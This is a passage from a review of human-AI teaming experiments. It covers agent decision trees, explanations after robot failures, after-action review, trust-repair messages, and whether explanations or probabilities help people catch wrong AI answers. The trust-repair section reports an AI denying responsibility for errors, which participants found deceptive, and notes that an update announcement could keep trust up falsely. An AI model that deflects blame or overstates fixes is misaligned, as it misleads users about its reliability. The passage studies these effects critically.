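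Planted failures are also unusually easy to explain, because they follow a rule. The same researchers had earlier trained an agent to play the arcade game Amidar and tried to explain its moves by examining what it would have done in slightly different situations, but they found no pattern. When they changed the board in small ways, or even removed the enemies, its score collapsed. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar positions and had no general rule. A more accurate explanation of that agent wouldn't have helped a teammate much, except by warning her not to rely on it.

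### Being told how the agents go wrong

Knowing about an agent's faults can also make people less careful. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025), 80 people placed food and a generator on a computer map of a storm-hit city. One AI agent suggested where to put the food and the other where to put the generator, and each was right half the time. The agents also combined two hazard maps into a summary, which was faulty in 6 of the 12 tasks.

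Half the participants always saw the same summary from both agents, so when it was wrong, they had no correct version to find. For the other half, only one agent's summary was wrong at a time, so a careful person could spot the conflict. Within each half, only some participants learned in advance how the agents made errors.

This knowledge made no difference to scores when the agents agreed, but when they disagreed, the people who hadn't been told did better on average. They took longer and opened more of the maps, apparently because the conflicting summaries made them more cautious. The informed participants were faster, reported less effort and accepted the agents' suggestions more often, but were no better at telling good suggestions from bad. Narayanan and Feigh attributed the informed participants' weaker start to an "illusion of understanding". Rismani and colleagues suspected something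 similar of people who learned how their writing assistant worked and then missed more of its mistakes.

Narayanan and Feigh also argue that the informed group caught up, since its scores rose significantly over the 12 tasks and the other group's didn't. Scores rose by 1.03 points per task in the informed group and 0.57 in the other, each with a standard error of about 0.4. The difference of 0.46 has a standard error of nearly 0.6, so the data don't show that either group learned faster. The informed participants clearly saved time and effort. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the consequences of a misplaced generator are.

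The StarCraft players could act on what they learned by switching the AI off or moving the enemies. Here the useful response was to check the maps, which people could do without knowing anything about the agents.

### Letting people edit the tree

A person who finds a fault in an agent's tree might prefer to fix it. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, let people do this in Overcooked, where a player and an agent share a kitchen and score points for each soup they deliver. Fifty people, ten to a group, played four rounds in each of two kitchens:

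| Group | Agent | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The player saw the tree and could change it |
| Retraining | Tree | Software adjusted the tree to suit the player, who then saw it |
| Viewing | Tree | The player saw the tree, which stayed the same |
| Hidden | Same tree | The player saw nothing |
| Network | Neural network | The player saw nothing |

The comparison between viewing and hiding the tree is the cleanest test of whether understanding the agent's rules improves team performance. Both groups had the same agent, and seeing the tree gave the viewing group no measurable advantage. They read it during breaks, so distraction from cooking can't explain the result.

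There are other possible reasons. After the researchers removed redundant branches, the trees had only two and three leaves, so players may have learned the rules by watching. The leaves also held probabilities, so even someone who knew the whole tree couldn't always predict what the agent would do next. Finally, with groups of ten, a comparison between two groups has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large.

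The editing group outscored the viewing group in one kitchen, where players could work separately or pass each other ingredients for more valuable soups. Its scores there also rose over the four rounds. In the other kitchen, a barrier forced the players to pass everything across, and no group improved significantly. The editing group's average there fell after the first round before recovering.

Teams with the neural network, which nobody could inspect, outscored every other group in the kitchen with the barrier and every group except the editors in the other kitchen. This isn't a fair test of transparency, because the network played better from the start. With simulated partners, it averaged 403 points to the tree's 315 in the first kitchen and 295 to 171 in the second. But developers may face this choice between a stronger network and a more readable tree, since small trees are harder to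 train. No team came close to the 408 points that two simple hand-written programs scored in the second kitchen by sharing ingredients.

A higher score after editing doesn't prove that the player understood the agent better, because she may have improved its cooking by trial and error. The retraining group also improved in the second kitchen, even though its players made no edits themselves.

Prior knowledge also mattered: in the second kitchen, people who knew decision trees well improved more. This fits the highway experiment, where people with computing experience seemed to get most of the benefit from a tree. Ratings of the editing tool averaged 58 out of 100 and ranged from good to very poor. Paleja and colleagues suggest letting people describe and change trees in ordinary language. In *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, Gu, Siu and colleagues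 (2025) later adapted the tree agent for a new version of the Minecraft game, in which players ask a language model about the agent's decisions after they finish building.

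## What does an explanation given after a failure repair?

The agents in the Minecraft and Overcooked experiments mostly succeeded at their tasks, so players had few failures to make sense of. After watching an AI fail, a person may need to find the cause and fix it, decide what to do differently next time, or decide whether to keep using the system. Researchers have tested explanations for each of these purposes, but seldom in the same experiment.

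### Helping a robot that is stuck

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied robots that stop mid-task and need help from whoever is nearby. Online participants watched a simulated robot try to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Each person saw it succeed three times, then fail six times with no explanation, then fail twelve more times with one of five kinds of message. After each failure, participants named the cause and suggested a remedy.

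The messages differed in whether they gave the reason for the failure and whether they mentioned the last step the robot had completed. For an object hidden behind something else, they went roughly like this:

| Kind of message | Content |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Failed action | The robot couldn't find the object |
| Failed action and reason | It couldn't find the object because something hides it from view |
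| Failed action and last step | It finished scanning but couldn't find the object |
| All three | It finished scanning but couldn't find the object because something hides it from view |

Messages that gave the reason for the robot's failure improved diagnosis more than silence or messages without a reason. The robot's search can fail because an object is blocked from view or because it isn't there, so someone who hears only that the search failed can't tell whether to clear the view or fetch the object. The evidence that reasons help people choose a remedy is weaker. People who heard the reason improved more than people who heard nothing, but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over messages that left the reason out.

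They also recommend mentioning the last completed step, though their comparisons support this less firmly. The groups told about that step did better than the group told nothing, but they were also told which action failed. No reported comparison shows that mentioning the last step improves a message that already gives the reason, and with 13 to 15 people per group, a small benefit would have been hard to detect. The full message did help with both diagnosis and remedy when the fault was inside the robot, where pictures of the scene gave no clue.

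In a second experiment, Das and colleagues trained a neural network to write the full messages. Its explanations were right about 82% of the time in an office it hadn't seen in training. Participants who read messages from the best version improved about as much as those who read hand-written ones, though the groups were again small. The network sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to its neighbours, which could lead a helper to do the wrong thing.

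These scores show how well people diagnose a failure right after reading a message that contains most of the answer. Participants never had to diagnose a later failure without their messages, so the experiment can't show whether they learned anything lasting about the robot.

*Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing that. Over four rounds, fifty-five people worked with a real robot to fill a shelf with household objects. When the robot failed, it gave a short message naming the failed action, a medium one that added the cause, or a detailed one that also mentioned what it had managed to do. The person then had to step in.

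How much a detailed explanation helped depended on the failure. When the robot couldn't grip an object, people usually knew what to do whichever explanation it gave. When it couldn't reach the right place on the shelf, 2 of 11 people fixed the problem in the first round after a short explanation, compared with 20 of 33 after a detailed one. Khanna and colleagues think some of the people who didn't fix it understood that the robot couldn't place the object but not why, so they put it on the upper shelf instead of the lower one.

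More detail didn't always help. When an object was too heavy for the robot to carry, 9 of 11 people succeeded with the short message, 6 of 11 with the medium one and 32 of 33 with the detailed one. By the third round, everyone in the medium group succeeded. The messages also differed in how the robot asked for help. After the shelf failure, the short request was "Place it for me", while the detailed one specified the part of the shelf beyond the robot's reach. People may have done better because the instruction was better, whether or not they understood the cause.

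Two groups of 11 people started with detailed messages but heard only short ones by the third round, when 2 people in one group and 4 in the other fixed the shelf failure. Among people who still got detailed messages, 8 of 11 fixed it. Khanna and colleagues treat these results as comparable because the differences weren't statistically significant, but with groups this small, even a gap between 4 and 8 successes can easily fail to reach significance. The results are at least as consistent with people having depended on the instruction in the detailed messages each time.

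One of these groups got no spoken message in the fourth round, which makes it the best test of what people had retained. But the paper reports this group's results inconsistently. Its published success rates show that 5 of 11 people fixed the shelf failure, up from 2, while its text describes a decline and concludes that people still weren't ready to manage without an explanation.

Satisfaction ratings in the first round didn't differ significantly between the three levels of detail, although the detailed message more than tripled the success rate on the shelf failure.

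### After-action review

A robot that can't reach a shelf knows roughly what went wrong. When an AI plays a losing game or drives into a truck, someone has to work out which of its many decisions was at fault. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted a procedure that the US Army devised in the 1970s to review soldiers' performance after training. The Army's version is a group discussion. In the AI version, a facilitator takes one person through seven steps, shown here with possible answers for the invented car that hit the vehicle ahead:

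| Step | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules | How will the review work, and what is the situation? | We will go through a highway drive in short stretches |
| 2. Objective | What is the AI trying to achieve? | To keep moving without a collision |
| 3. Expectation | What should happen next? | It should brake, because the gap is short and both lanes are blocked |
| 4. Event | What actually happened? | It held its speed and crashed |
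| 5. Cause | Why did it happen? | Perhaps it didn't detect the truck |
| 6. Change | Would you let the AI make this decision for you, and what would you change? | Not in dense traffic, and I would make it brake |
| 7. Lessons | What went well, what didn't, and what should be different next time? | Lane changes were fine, but it can't cope when it is boxed in |

As she reviews the drive or game, the person repeats steps 3 to 6, so she can find a bad decision made well before the crash. In step 5, she explains the cause herself before she sees the AI's explanation. Here the AI's explanation would show that the car detected the truck but had no rule for braking. Because she has already committed to a different answer, she is less likely to feel that she knew it all along.

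The answers also record how her mental model changed. But in the third step she says what the AI *should* do, so to measure that change, a researcher would also have to ask what she thinks it *will* do.

Dodge and colleagues' own studies were qualitative, and participants said the process helped them organise their thoughts. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, then ran a controlled experiment with 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a class in AI. (Roli Khanna led this study, and Parag Khanna led the shelf study.) Participants watched an AI lose a StarCraft 2 game and looked for problems in its reasoning at two points.

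Both groups saw the same explanation, a search tree showing the moves the AI had considered, the positions it expected to result and its estimated chance of winning. The tree contained ten known bugs. In one, the AI estimated its chance of winning at over 99% if it built one marine but at 0.1% if it built two. The bugs had arisen naturally in training, though the researchers exaggerated some that were too subtle for people in pilot tests.

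| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of reports that matched a known bug | 18% | 12% |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |

People who used the review found nearly three times as many bugs, mainly because they reported twice as many problems, but also because a larger share of their reports were correct. Khanna and colleagues report that users of the review were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure comes from an odds ratio, which makes the difference look larger than a ratio of the two success rates would.

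Even with the review, people missed about three quarters of the bugs in a two-hour session. The 18% is probably a harsh measure, since it counts only the ten known bugs even though the researchers had told participants to report anything they considered a problem. A fair complaint about the AI's strategy would have counted as a miss.

It isn't clear which part of the review helped. Participants who used it had to say why the AI acted as it did and what they would change, and had to finish one row of the tree before starting another. They could also label the problems they found, and they spent significantly longer on the task. A comparison group that spent as long on the tree without the questions would show how much of the benefit came from time alone.

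This experiment, too, measured diagnosis. All participants also predicted the AI's next move before each of the two decisions, but this was to get them thinking, and the main results don't concern those predictions. The experiment shows that people can get more from the same explanation when they have a procedure for using it. Whether they would then anticipate the AI's next mistake remains untested.

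Software can take over some of the facilitator's work. The review tool that Gu and colleagues built for Minecraft plays the player's and the agent's views side by side and gives a language model a timestamped record of events. A player who notices the agent chopping wood when she already has enough can ask which part of its decision tree it was following. If the answer is correct, she doesn't have to trace the agent's path through the tree herself.

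### Apologies, denials, promises and updates

Research on trust repair addresses a different problem, that people may abandon a system after it fails. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people judge whether a simulated AI had named pictures correctly. Half the participants saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures showed familiar things, such as a cat, and others showed obscure animals or invented shapes, so people could check only some of the AI's answers.

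The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80% for the first ten pictures, 20% for the next ten and 80% for the last ten. Before the last ten, most participants saw a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. The rest saw no message. None of the messages identified the cause of the errors.

The final trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, differed from those of the group without a message as follows (calculated from the published comparisons):

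| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update had the highest average and did significantly better than no message, a promise or a denial, but Pareek and colleagues report no significant difference between it and the apology. The apology also did significantly better than the denial. Some participants found the denial deceptive because they had seen the mistakes themselves. Some liked the apology because the AI seemed to regret its errors, while others dismissed it because an AI has no feelings.

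Since the AI's accuracy was the same for everyone, the messages must have caused the differences in trust. After the update message, average trust rose above its level before the errors, although the AI was only as accurate as it had been at the start. No group saw the update message while the AI stayed at 20% accuracy, so the experiment can't show how long a false announcement can keep trust up when people can see the mistakes continuing.

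Participants were more likely to accept the AI's name for an unfamiliar animal if it had just named a familiar one correctly. But over the whole experiment, they judged its answers about unfamiliar animals correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing.

Even an admission of error with almost no detail can improve ratings. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that sometimes froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip it. One version of the robot carried on as if nothing had happened. Another apologised, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary. A third named the fault, apologised and corrected the mistake, except when it had frozen.

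People rated both versions of the robot that admitted a problem above the silent one. The vague admission could prompt someone to check the puzzle, but it gave no hint of what to look for next time. Tabatabaei and colleagues can't say how much the third version's specific explanation contributed, because that robot also repaired some of its mistakes. They also cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell further after a robot's second failure if it had promised to improve after the first than if it had offered no response.

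### Explaining a bad investment

In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) tested an explanation given after a failure with 294 South Korean adults who had invested in funds. Participants read three rounds of hypothetical advice from a human expert or an AI. For about two thirds of them, the second recommendation lost money. Half of those participants then received an explanation that covered the adviser's limitations, how to treat later recommendations, and causes of the loss, such as a decline in biotech shares.

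Han and Ko report that trust recovered significantly more between the second and third rounds with the explanation than without it. The average ratings at the start and end make this less impressive:

| Group | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error, then explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

The two groups that saw an error ended within 0.02 points of each other, so if one recovered more, it must have started from a lower point. As Han and Ko describe the procedure, participants rated their trust in the second round before they read the explanation, so the explanation can't have caused that lower rating. The explanation may have sped up the recovery of a group that happened to react more strongly to the loss, or that group may simply have had more room to recover. Trust also rose in the group that saw no error,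 which suggests that familiarity with the task contributed.

These averages combine human and AI advisers. Han and Ko also asked only for ratings and intentions, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone became better at spotting bad advice. An explanation about biotech shares might help an investor judge the next biotech fund. It would help her less in predicting the adviser's behavior unless she also learned why it had recommended the original fund.

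### Trust without better predictions

Restored trust can make decisions worse, as the invoice example shows. Anna's single estimate for all invoices fell from 80% to 73% after one misreading. This was below her 75% cut-off, so she began checking every invoice. Suppose the AI reads every typed invoice correctly but only 60% of handwritten ones, Anna receives ten of each, and her checks catch every error.

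| What Anna hears | Her estimate, typed | Her estimate, handwritten | Invoices checked | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 73% | 20 | 0 |
| A general reassurance | 80% | 80% | 0 | 4 |
| That it often misreads handwriting | 100% | 60% | 10 | 0 |

The reassurance restores her trust to a level that matches the AI's overall accuracy of 16 out of 20 invoices, but it also leads her to accept four errors she would otherwise have caught. The specific explanation raises her trust in the AI on typed invoices and lowers it on handwritten ones. A single trust rating could easily make the reassurance look better, because the reassurance raises her trust on every invoice.

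A message that persuades someone to return to a system can still be useful even if she can't predict its next error. If the system makes one unpredictable mistake in a thousand cases, there may be no pattern to learn, and she is worse off if she gives it up after seeing that mistake. Restored trust can also be justified when developers have fixed the fault. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, the AI did improve, so people had good reason to trust it more than they had while it was performing badly.

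The amount of evidence a person needs before believing in a fix depends on the fault. Suppose she starts with even odds that an announced update has raised accuracy from 20% to 80%. Each correct answer is four times as likely if the update worked (0.8 / 0.2), so correct answers on three animals she recognizes would raise the odds to 64 to 1, which is enough to believe in the fix.

Now suppose the original fault caused an error in only one case in a hundred and the AI made no other mistakes. Even without a fix, it would get 50 cases in a row right about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Such a run is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked, and should raise her confidence in it only from 50% to about 62%.

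She could learn much more from a case of the kind that used to fail. For the invented car, that means a short gap with both lanes blocked. She would learn almost nothing about whether it now brakes there from hours on an open road. But someone has to diagnose the fault before anyone can choose the right test.

Users often can't investigate a failure alone, and institutions may have to do it for them. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a review process for hospitals, modelled on the meetings in which doctors discuss cases that went badly. Clinicians would record what the AI produced, what a safe output would have been and how they noticed the problem, but they wouldn't have to investigate the technical cause. A panel from several disciplines would classify the failure, assign a corrective action and track it. The proposal has no experimental results to support it, but such a record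 could give clinicians a better reason to trust the system again than an apology or a bare announcement of an update.

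## When do written reasons, heat maps and probabilities help people overrule a wrong answer?

People usually have to decide whether to accept an AI's answer as soon as they read it, using only their own judgement and whatever the AI shows alongside the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of support for that decision in three experiments with university students, two using visual puzzles and one using verbal logic questions.

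### More confident, but no more accurate

Each puzzle showed a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it. In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanation was either a few lines of text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, or a heat map from DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles. The researchers made the heat map by covering one small square of the image at a time and recording how much DCNet's score for its chosen answer changed.

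| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy, but the explanation only raised their confidence. No group looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from the third look itself.

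The explanations didn't help people catch mistakes either. When the AI had contradicted a participant and was wrong, 34% of the participants' answers were right before the explanation and 34% after it. The sample was small enough to miss a modest effect. People's initial confidence did predict whether they switched. The least confident participants adopted the AI's conflicting answer 82% of the time, and the most confident 36% of the time.

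### Opposite rankings on shapes and arguments

In the two larger experiments, each participant solved ten problems with one kind of support, and each group had 20 people. The researchers picked problems so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Recovery meant replacing a wrong answer with the right one, so accuracy follows from two rates:

accuracy = 0.6 × (share of right answers accepted) + 0.4 × (share of wrong answers corrected)

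Someone who copied the AI every time would score 60%.

| Task | Support | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Answer and language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic | Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic | Answer and language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
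| Logic | Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic | Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

(The accuracy in the first row is calculated from the two rates beside it.)

On the puzzles, people without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI support, including one shown only the AI's answer and one shown a heat map, scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. So no group did noticeably better than a person who copied the AI's answers would have.

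People corrected 30 of 80 wrong answers when they saw the probabilities and 13 of 80 when they saw the written explanation. Each group had 20 people, who each faced four mistakes. The gap looks large, but the test across all four groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .055).

Probabilities might help people doubt a wrong answer and choose a better one. Suppose an AI choosing among eight options gives option 3 a 34% probability and option 7 a 29% probability. The participant can see from the small gap that the AI's answer is uncertain. If she rejects it, she can consider option 7 next instead of choosing among the other seven options without a hint.

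However, the group with written explanations judged Claude's answers, while the groups with probabilities and heat maps judged DCNet's. The answer-only group judged half from each. The researchers also selected ten puzzles separately for each condition. Claude's mistakes may have been harder to spot than DCNet's, or may have fallen on harder puzzles.

The logic questions came from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, the probabilities and one set of explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had prepared the expert explanations for an earlier experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Only people who read ChatGPT's explanations scored above the 60% they would have got by copying every AI answer. Their accuracy was 24 percentage points higher than that of people who saw only the answer. About 16 of those points came from accepting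 more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. They still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

The evidence on recovery is weaker than it appears in the paper, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test result for recovery as for accuracy (H = 22.30). Two different measures would hardly ever give identical results, so one of them is probably a copying error. The number is plausible for the accuracy scores, but the recovery rates could produce it only if people within each group had performed almost identically. The published rates correspond to 38, 29, 28 and 22 corrections out of 80 in each group, and a rough chi-square test on those counts, treating every answer as independent, gives p = .07. The advantage in accuracy is well supported, since the paper also includes separate comparisons with each of the other groups, but the difference in recovery is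 about as uncertain as it was on the puzzles.

### Does the format have to fit the task?

Cohen and colleagues suggest that support works best when it takes the same form as the task. If a written explanation for a visual puzzle is that the inner shape turns 45 degrees from one panel to the next, the reader has to translate the sentence back into shapes before she can check it. A logic question and its explanation are both in words. If the explanation is that option B is wrong because the passage uses "some" and not "all", she can check this by rereading the passage.

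Their own results only partly fit this idea. The heat map used a picture to explain a picture, and it brought no significant gain. The expert explanations used text to explain text, and people who read them scored 17 points lower than people who read ChatGPT's explanations.

The content of the explanations may matter more. For the logic questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two on every option, but for the puzzles they asked Claude to justify only the option it chose. When ChatGPT picked the wrong option, a reader could compare its explanations of that option and the right one. The experts' text was less suited to this comparison because Bansal and colleagues had written an argument for each wrong option. Claude also miscounted the shapes in some puzzles, and the researchers had to give it the correct counts, so its explanations might have been unhelpful in any format.

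The probabilities also differed in quality. DCNet tended to spread its probabilities over several options, whereas ChatGPT often gave a wrong answer a probability near 100%. ChatGPT's figures were numbers it wrote when asked how confident it was, and nobody had checked them against how often it was right. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what produced the contrast in results, because the puzzle and logic experiments differed in task, model, explanations and probabilities.

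Even accurate probabilities don't show which answers are wrong. If an AI assigns 70% to each of ten answers and seven are right, the three wrong ones have the same score as the rest. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability but, for this reason, didn't improve their decisions.

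Software may use these probabilities better than people do. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if a program had accepted DCNet's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were more than 10 points apart, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. All of that gain would have come from stopping people from overruling right answers, because recovery would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%.

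### Evidence a person can check

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) better separates the effect of format from the effect of checkability, because all the support it tested was text. Participants judged whether AI-generated answers matched a reference document, using the full document, passages that a search tool had retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages judged about as well as people with the full document, and worked faster. People with the explanation were also fast, but they relied on the AI too much and were less accurate. Long answers could make this worse.

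A reader can check an answer against a retrieved passage because the passage is part of the evidence. An explanation is an AI's interpretation of the evidence, so the reader has to go back to the document to check it, and the explanation doesn't save them that work.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) defines *error verifiability* as how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. This differs from simulatability, because people can predict an AI's answer without knowing whether it is right. The paper concludes that improving verifiability requires outside information suited to the subject. It also cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely make a human-AI team better than its best member, because they don't help people verify the AI's answer.

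*Show me the evidence* cites studies in which links to sources reduced over-reliance even though few participants opened them. This suggests that the links helped partly by reminding people that they could check the answer.

Research on medical images gives some support to both ideas. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports a large experiment in which clinicians received AI advice with written explanations, heat maps, or both. Written explanations alone led to severe over-reliance, but they could help when combined with a heat map. Perhaps the heat map showed clinicians where to look, so they could compare the text with the image. The result also fits Cohen and colleagues' view that words are poorly suited to a visual task. The advice was most useful when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, so that a wrong diagnosis came with a visibly wrong reason.

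### What a transcript shows about a translation

Speech translation is a good test of how well people can check an AI's output, because users who don't fully understand the original have to guess which sentences were translated wrongly. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) describes a game based on this problem, played by 45 people with different levels of French. Each of the 16 rounds had a short passage of spoken French, a machine translation of each sentence and a question about the passage. Before a separate AI answered the question from the translation, players could replace any sentence with a professional translation, but they lost points for each replacement.

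With four sentences, a right answer earned 12 points if the player replaced none of them, 9 if they replaced one, 6 if they replaced two and nothing if they replaced all four. A wrong answer lost 6 points. To do well, a player had to know which translation errors would matter, so the game was a fair practical test of a mental model. In 11 of the 16 rounds, an error in the translation would have led to a wrong answer.

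One group saw only the translation. A second also saw the system's French transcript of the audio, and a third saw highlights on the parts of the translation that another program had marked as errors.

The transcript lets a user find out where the error arose. Suppose the speaker says "la mer est calme" (the sea is calm) and the translation reads "The mother is calm". In French, "mer" and "mère" sound the same. If the transcript has "la mère", the system picked the wrong word when it listened, and the user should watch for other words that sound alike. If the transcript has "la mer", the system heard correctly and the fault lies in the translation. A highlight on "mother" would mark the error but give no hint of its cause. (The system doesn't necessarily translate from the transcript, so this is a clue and not a record of what it did.)

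| Support | Average score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| With transcript | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| With highlights | 38.5 | 70.0% |

Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts help people build better mental models and that highlights encourage over-reliance. But transcripts led by only 3 points overall, and the benefit is clear only among people with intermediate French, who averaged 56.7 with the transcript and 30.0 without it, in a comparison of six people with five. People with basic French scored slightly lower with the transcript, perhaps because they couldn't read it well enough. Fluent speakers also scored lower with it, 54.2 against 71.0. Han and colleagues suggest that fluent speakers listened less carefully once they had something to read, but with five people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

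Players with highlights answered the most questions correctly but earned the least, because they often replaced every highlighted sentence. Doing so could be reasonable. A player who sees two highlighted sentences and can't tell which one matters averages 1.5 points by replacing one at random, since she either gains 9 or loses 6. Replacing both guarantees her 6. The highlights showed where the errors were but not which ones would affect the answer, and players seem to have had little reason to work that out. The highlights were also better than most real ones would be, because the program that made them had access to a correct English version.

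The game also tracked how people learned over time, which most studies of explanations don't do. Intermediate and fluent speakers came closer to the best possible score as the rounds went on. People with basic French moved further from it as they began replacing more sentences to be safe. Players learned fastest from clumsy or incomplete translations and from words that sounded alike. They were slowest to notice that the system did worse on sports than on science, a pattern that was harder to see in any single sentence.

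### Explanations that are wrong

An AI can also give a right answer for a wrong reason. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, studied this with 160 people who classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. GPT-4o gave them advice that was always right, but for some participants the researchers had it give an explanation that didn't fit the style it named. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings without the AI's help.

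| Support | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While they had AI support, people shown incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people shown correct ones. The first group also overruled the AI's correct answers more often than any other group with AI support. This is under-reliance, although the paper calls it over-reliance.

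Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone. The later test supports this only weakly. The gap between people given incorrect explanations and those given correct ones is no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .085). People given incorrect explanations scored only 2 points lower than people given none, and higher than people who had never had the AI. A simpler reading is that correct explanations may have taught people something extra and incorrect ones did not.

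Participants' written descriptions of the three styles give better evidence of harm. A language model graded them, and people who had read incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, significantly below the 62.4% of people who had seen only the answers. This matters for recovery even though the AI's answers were all correct here. To overrule a wrong answer later, a person needs to know what an Art Deco building looks like, and a bad explanation of a right answer can damage that knowledge without anything appearing to be wrong.

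In *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues asked 136 people to identify 12 birds before and after seeing an AI's answer. They classed 83 of the participants as experts based on a test. The AI was right half the time. Half of its explanations fitted the species it had named and half did not, whether or not that species was the right one. Some participants read a description of the bird's features, and others saw three photographs of supposedly similar birds.

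An explanation could count as correct if it matched the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. If the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, a "correct" explanation would be three photographs of orange-crowned warblers. Such photographs misled experts. When experts had started with the right answer and the AI contradicted it, they kept their answer 29% of the time if the photographs matched the AI's mistake and 57% if they didn't.

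Mismatched photographs could help experts overrule a wrong answer in two ways. Photographs of three different species would suggest that the AI was mixing them up. Some photographs also showed the bird's true species, which supported the expert's judgment over the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues found no comparable effect with written descriptions, perhaps because a wrong detail in a sentence is easier to miss than a photograph of the wrong bird.

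This suggests that pictures are not always suited to visual tasks. The photographs were easier to check than the text, but an expert who compared them with the AI's answer learned only whether the AI was consistent. If the AI named the wrong species and showed three good photographs of it, the photographs would still match the answer. To tell whether the answer was right, she had to compare the photographs with the bird in front of her, which is difficult when two warblers look similar.

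Non-experts identified fewer than 10% of the birds on their own and about 45% with the AI, a little less than the 50% they would have got by copying it. Experts identified nearly half on their own and about 56% with the AI, so they were the only group to do better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone.

### Do explanations just make people agree?

The best-known evidence that explanations make people accept an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, comes from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert explanations from that experiment. In earlier studies, the AI was usually much better than the people, so anything that made them agree with it raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions.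 The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, a baseline that is harder to beat than the answer alone.

People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't significantly improve their results. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Also explaining the AI's second choice, but only when the AI was unsure, made people less likely to follow its doubtful answers. This didn't make the team significantly more accurate, possibly because people who distrusted an answer still couldn't always find the right one.

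Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation of its answer did 5 points better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were obvious to most people, and participants got feedback after every review, so they may have learned to ignore the AI.

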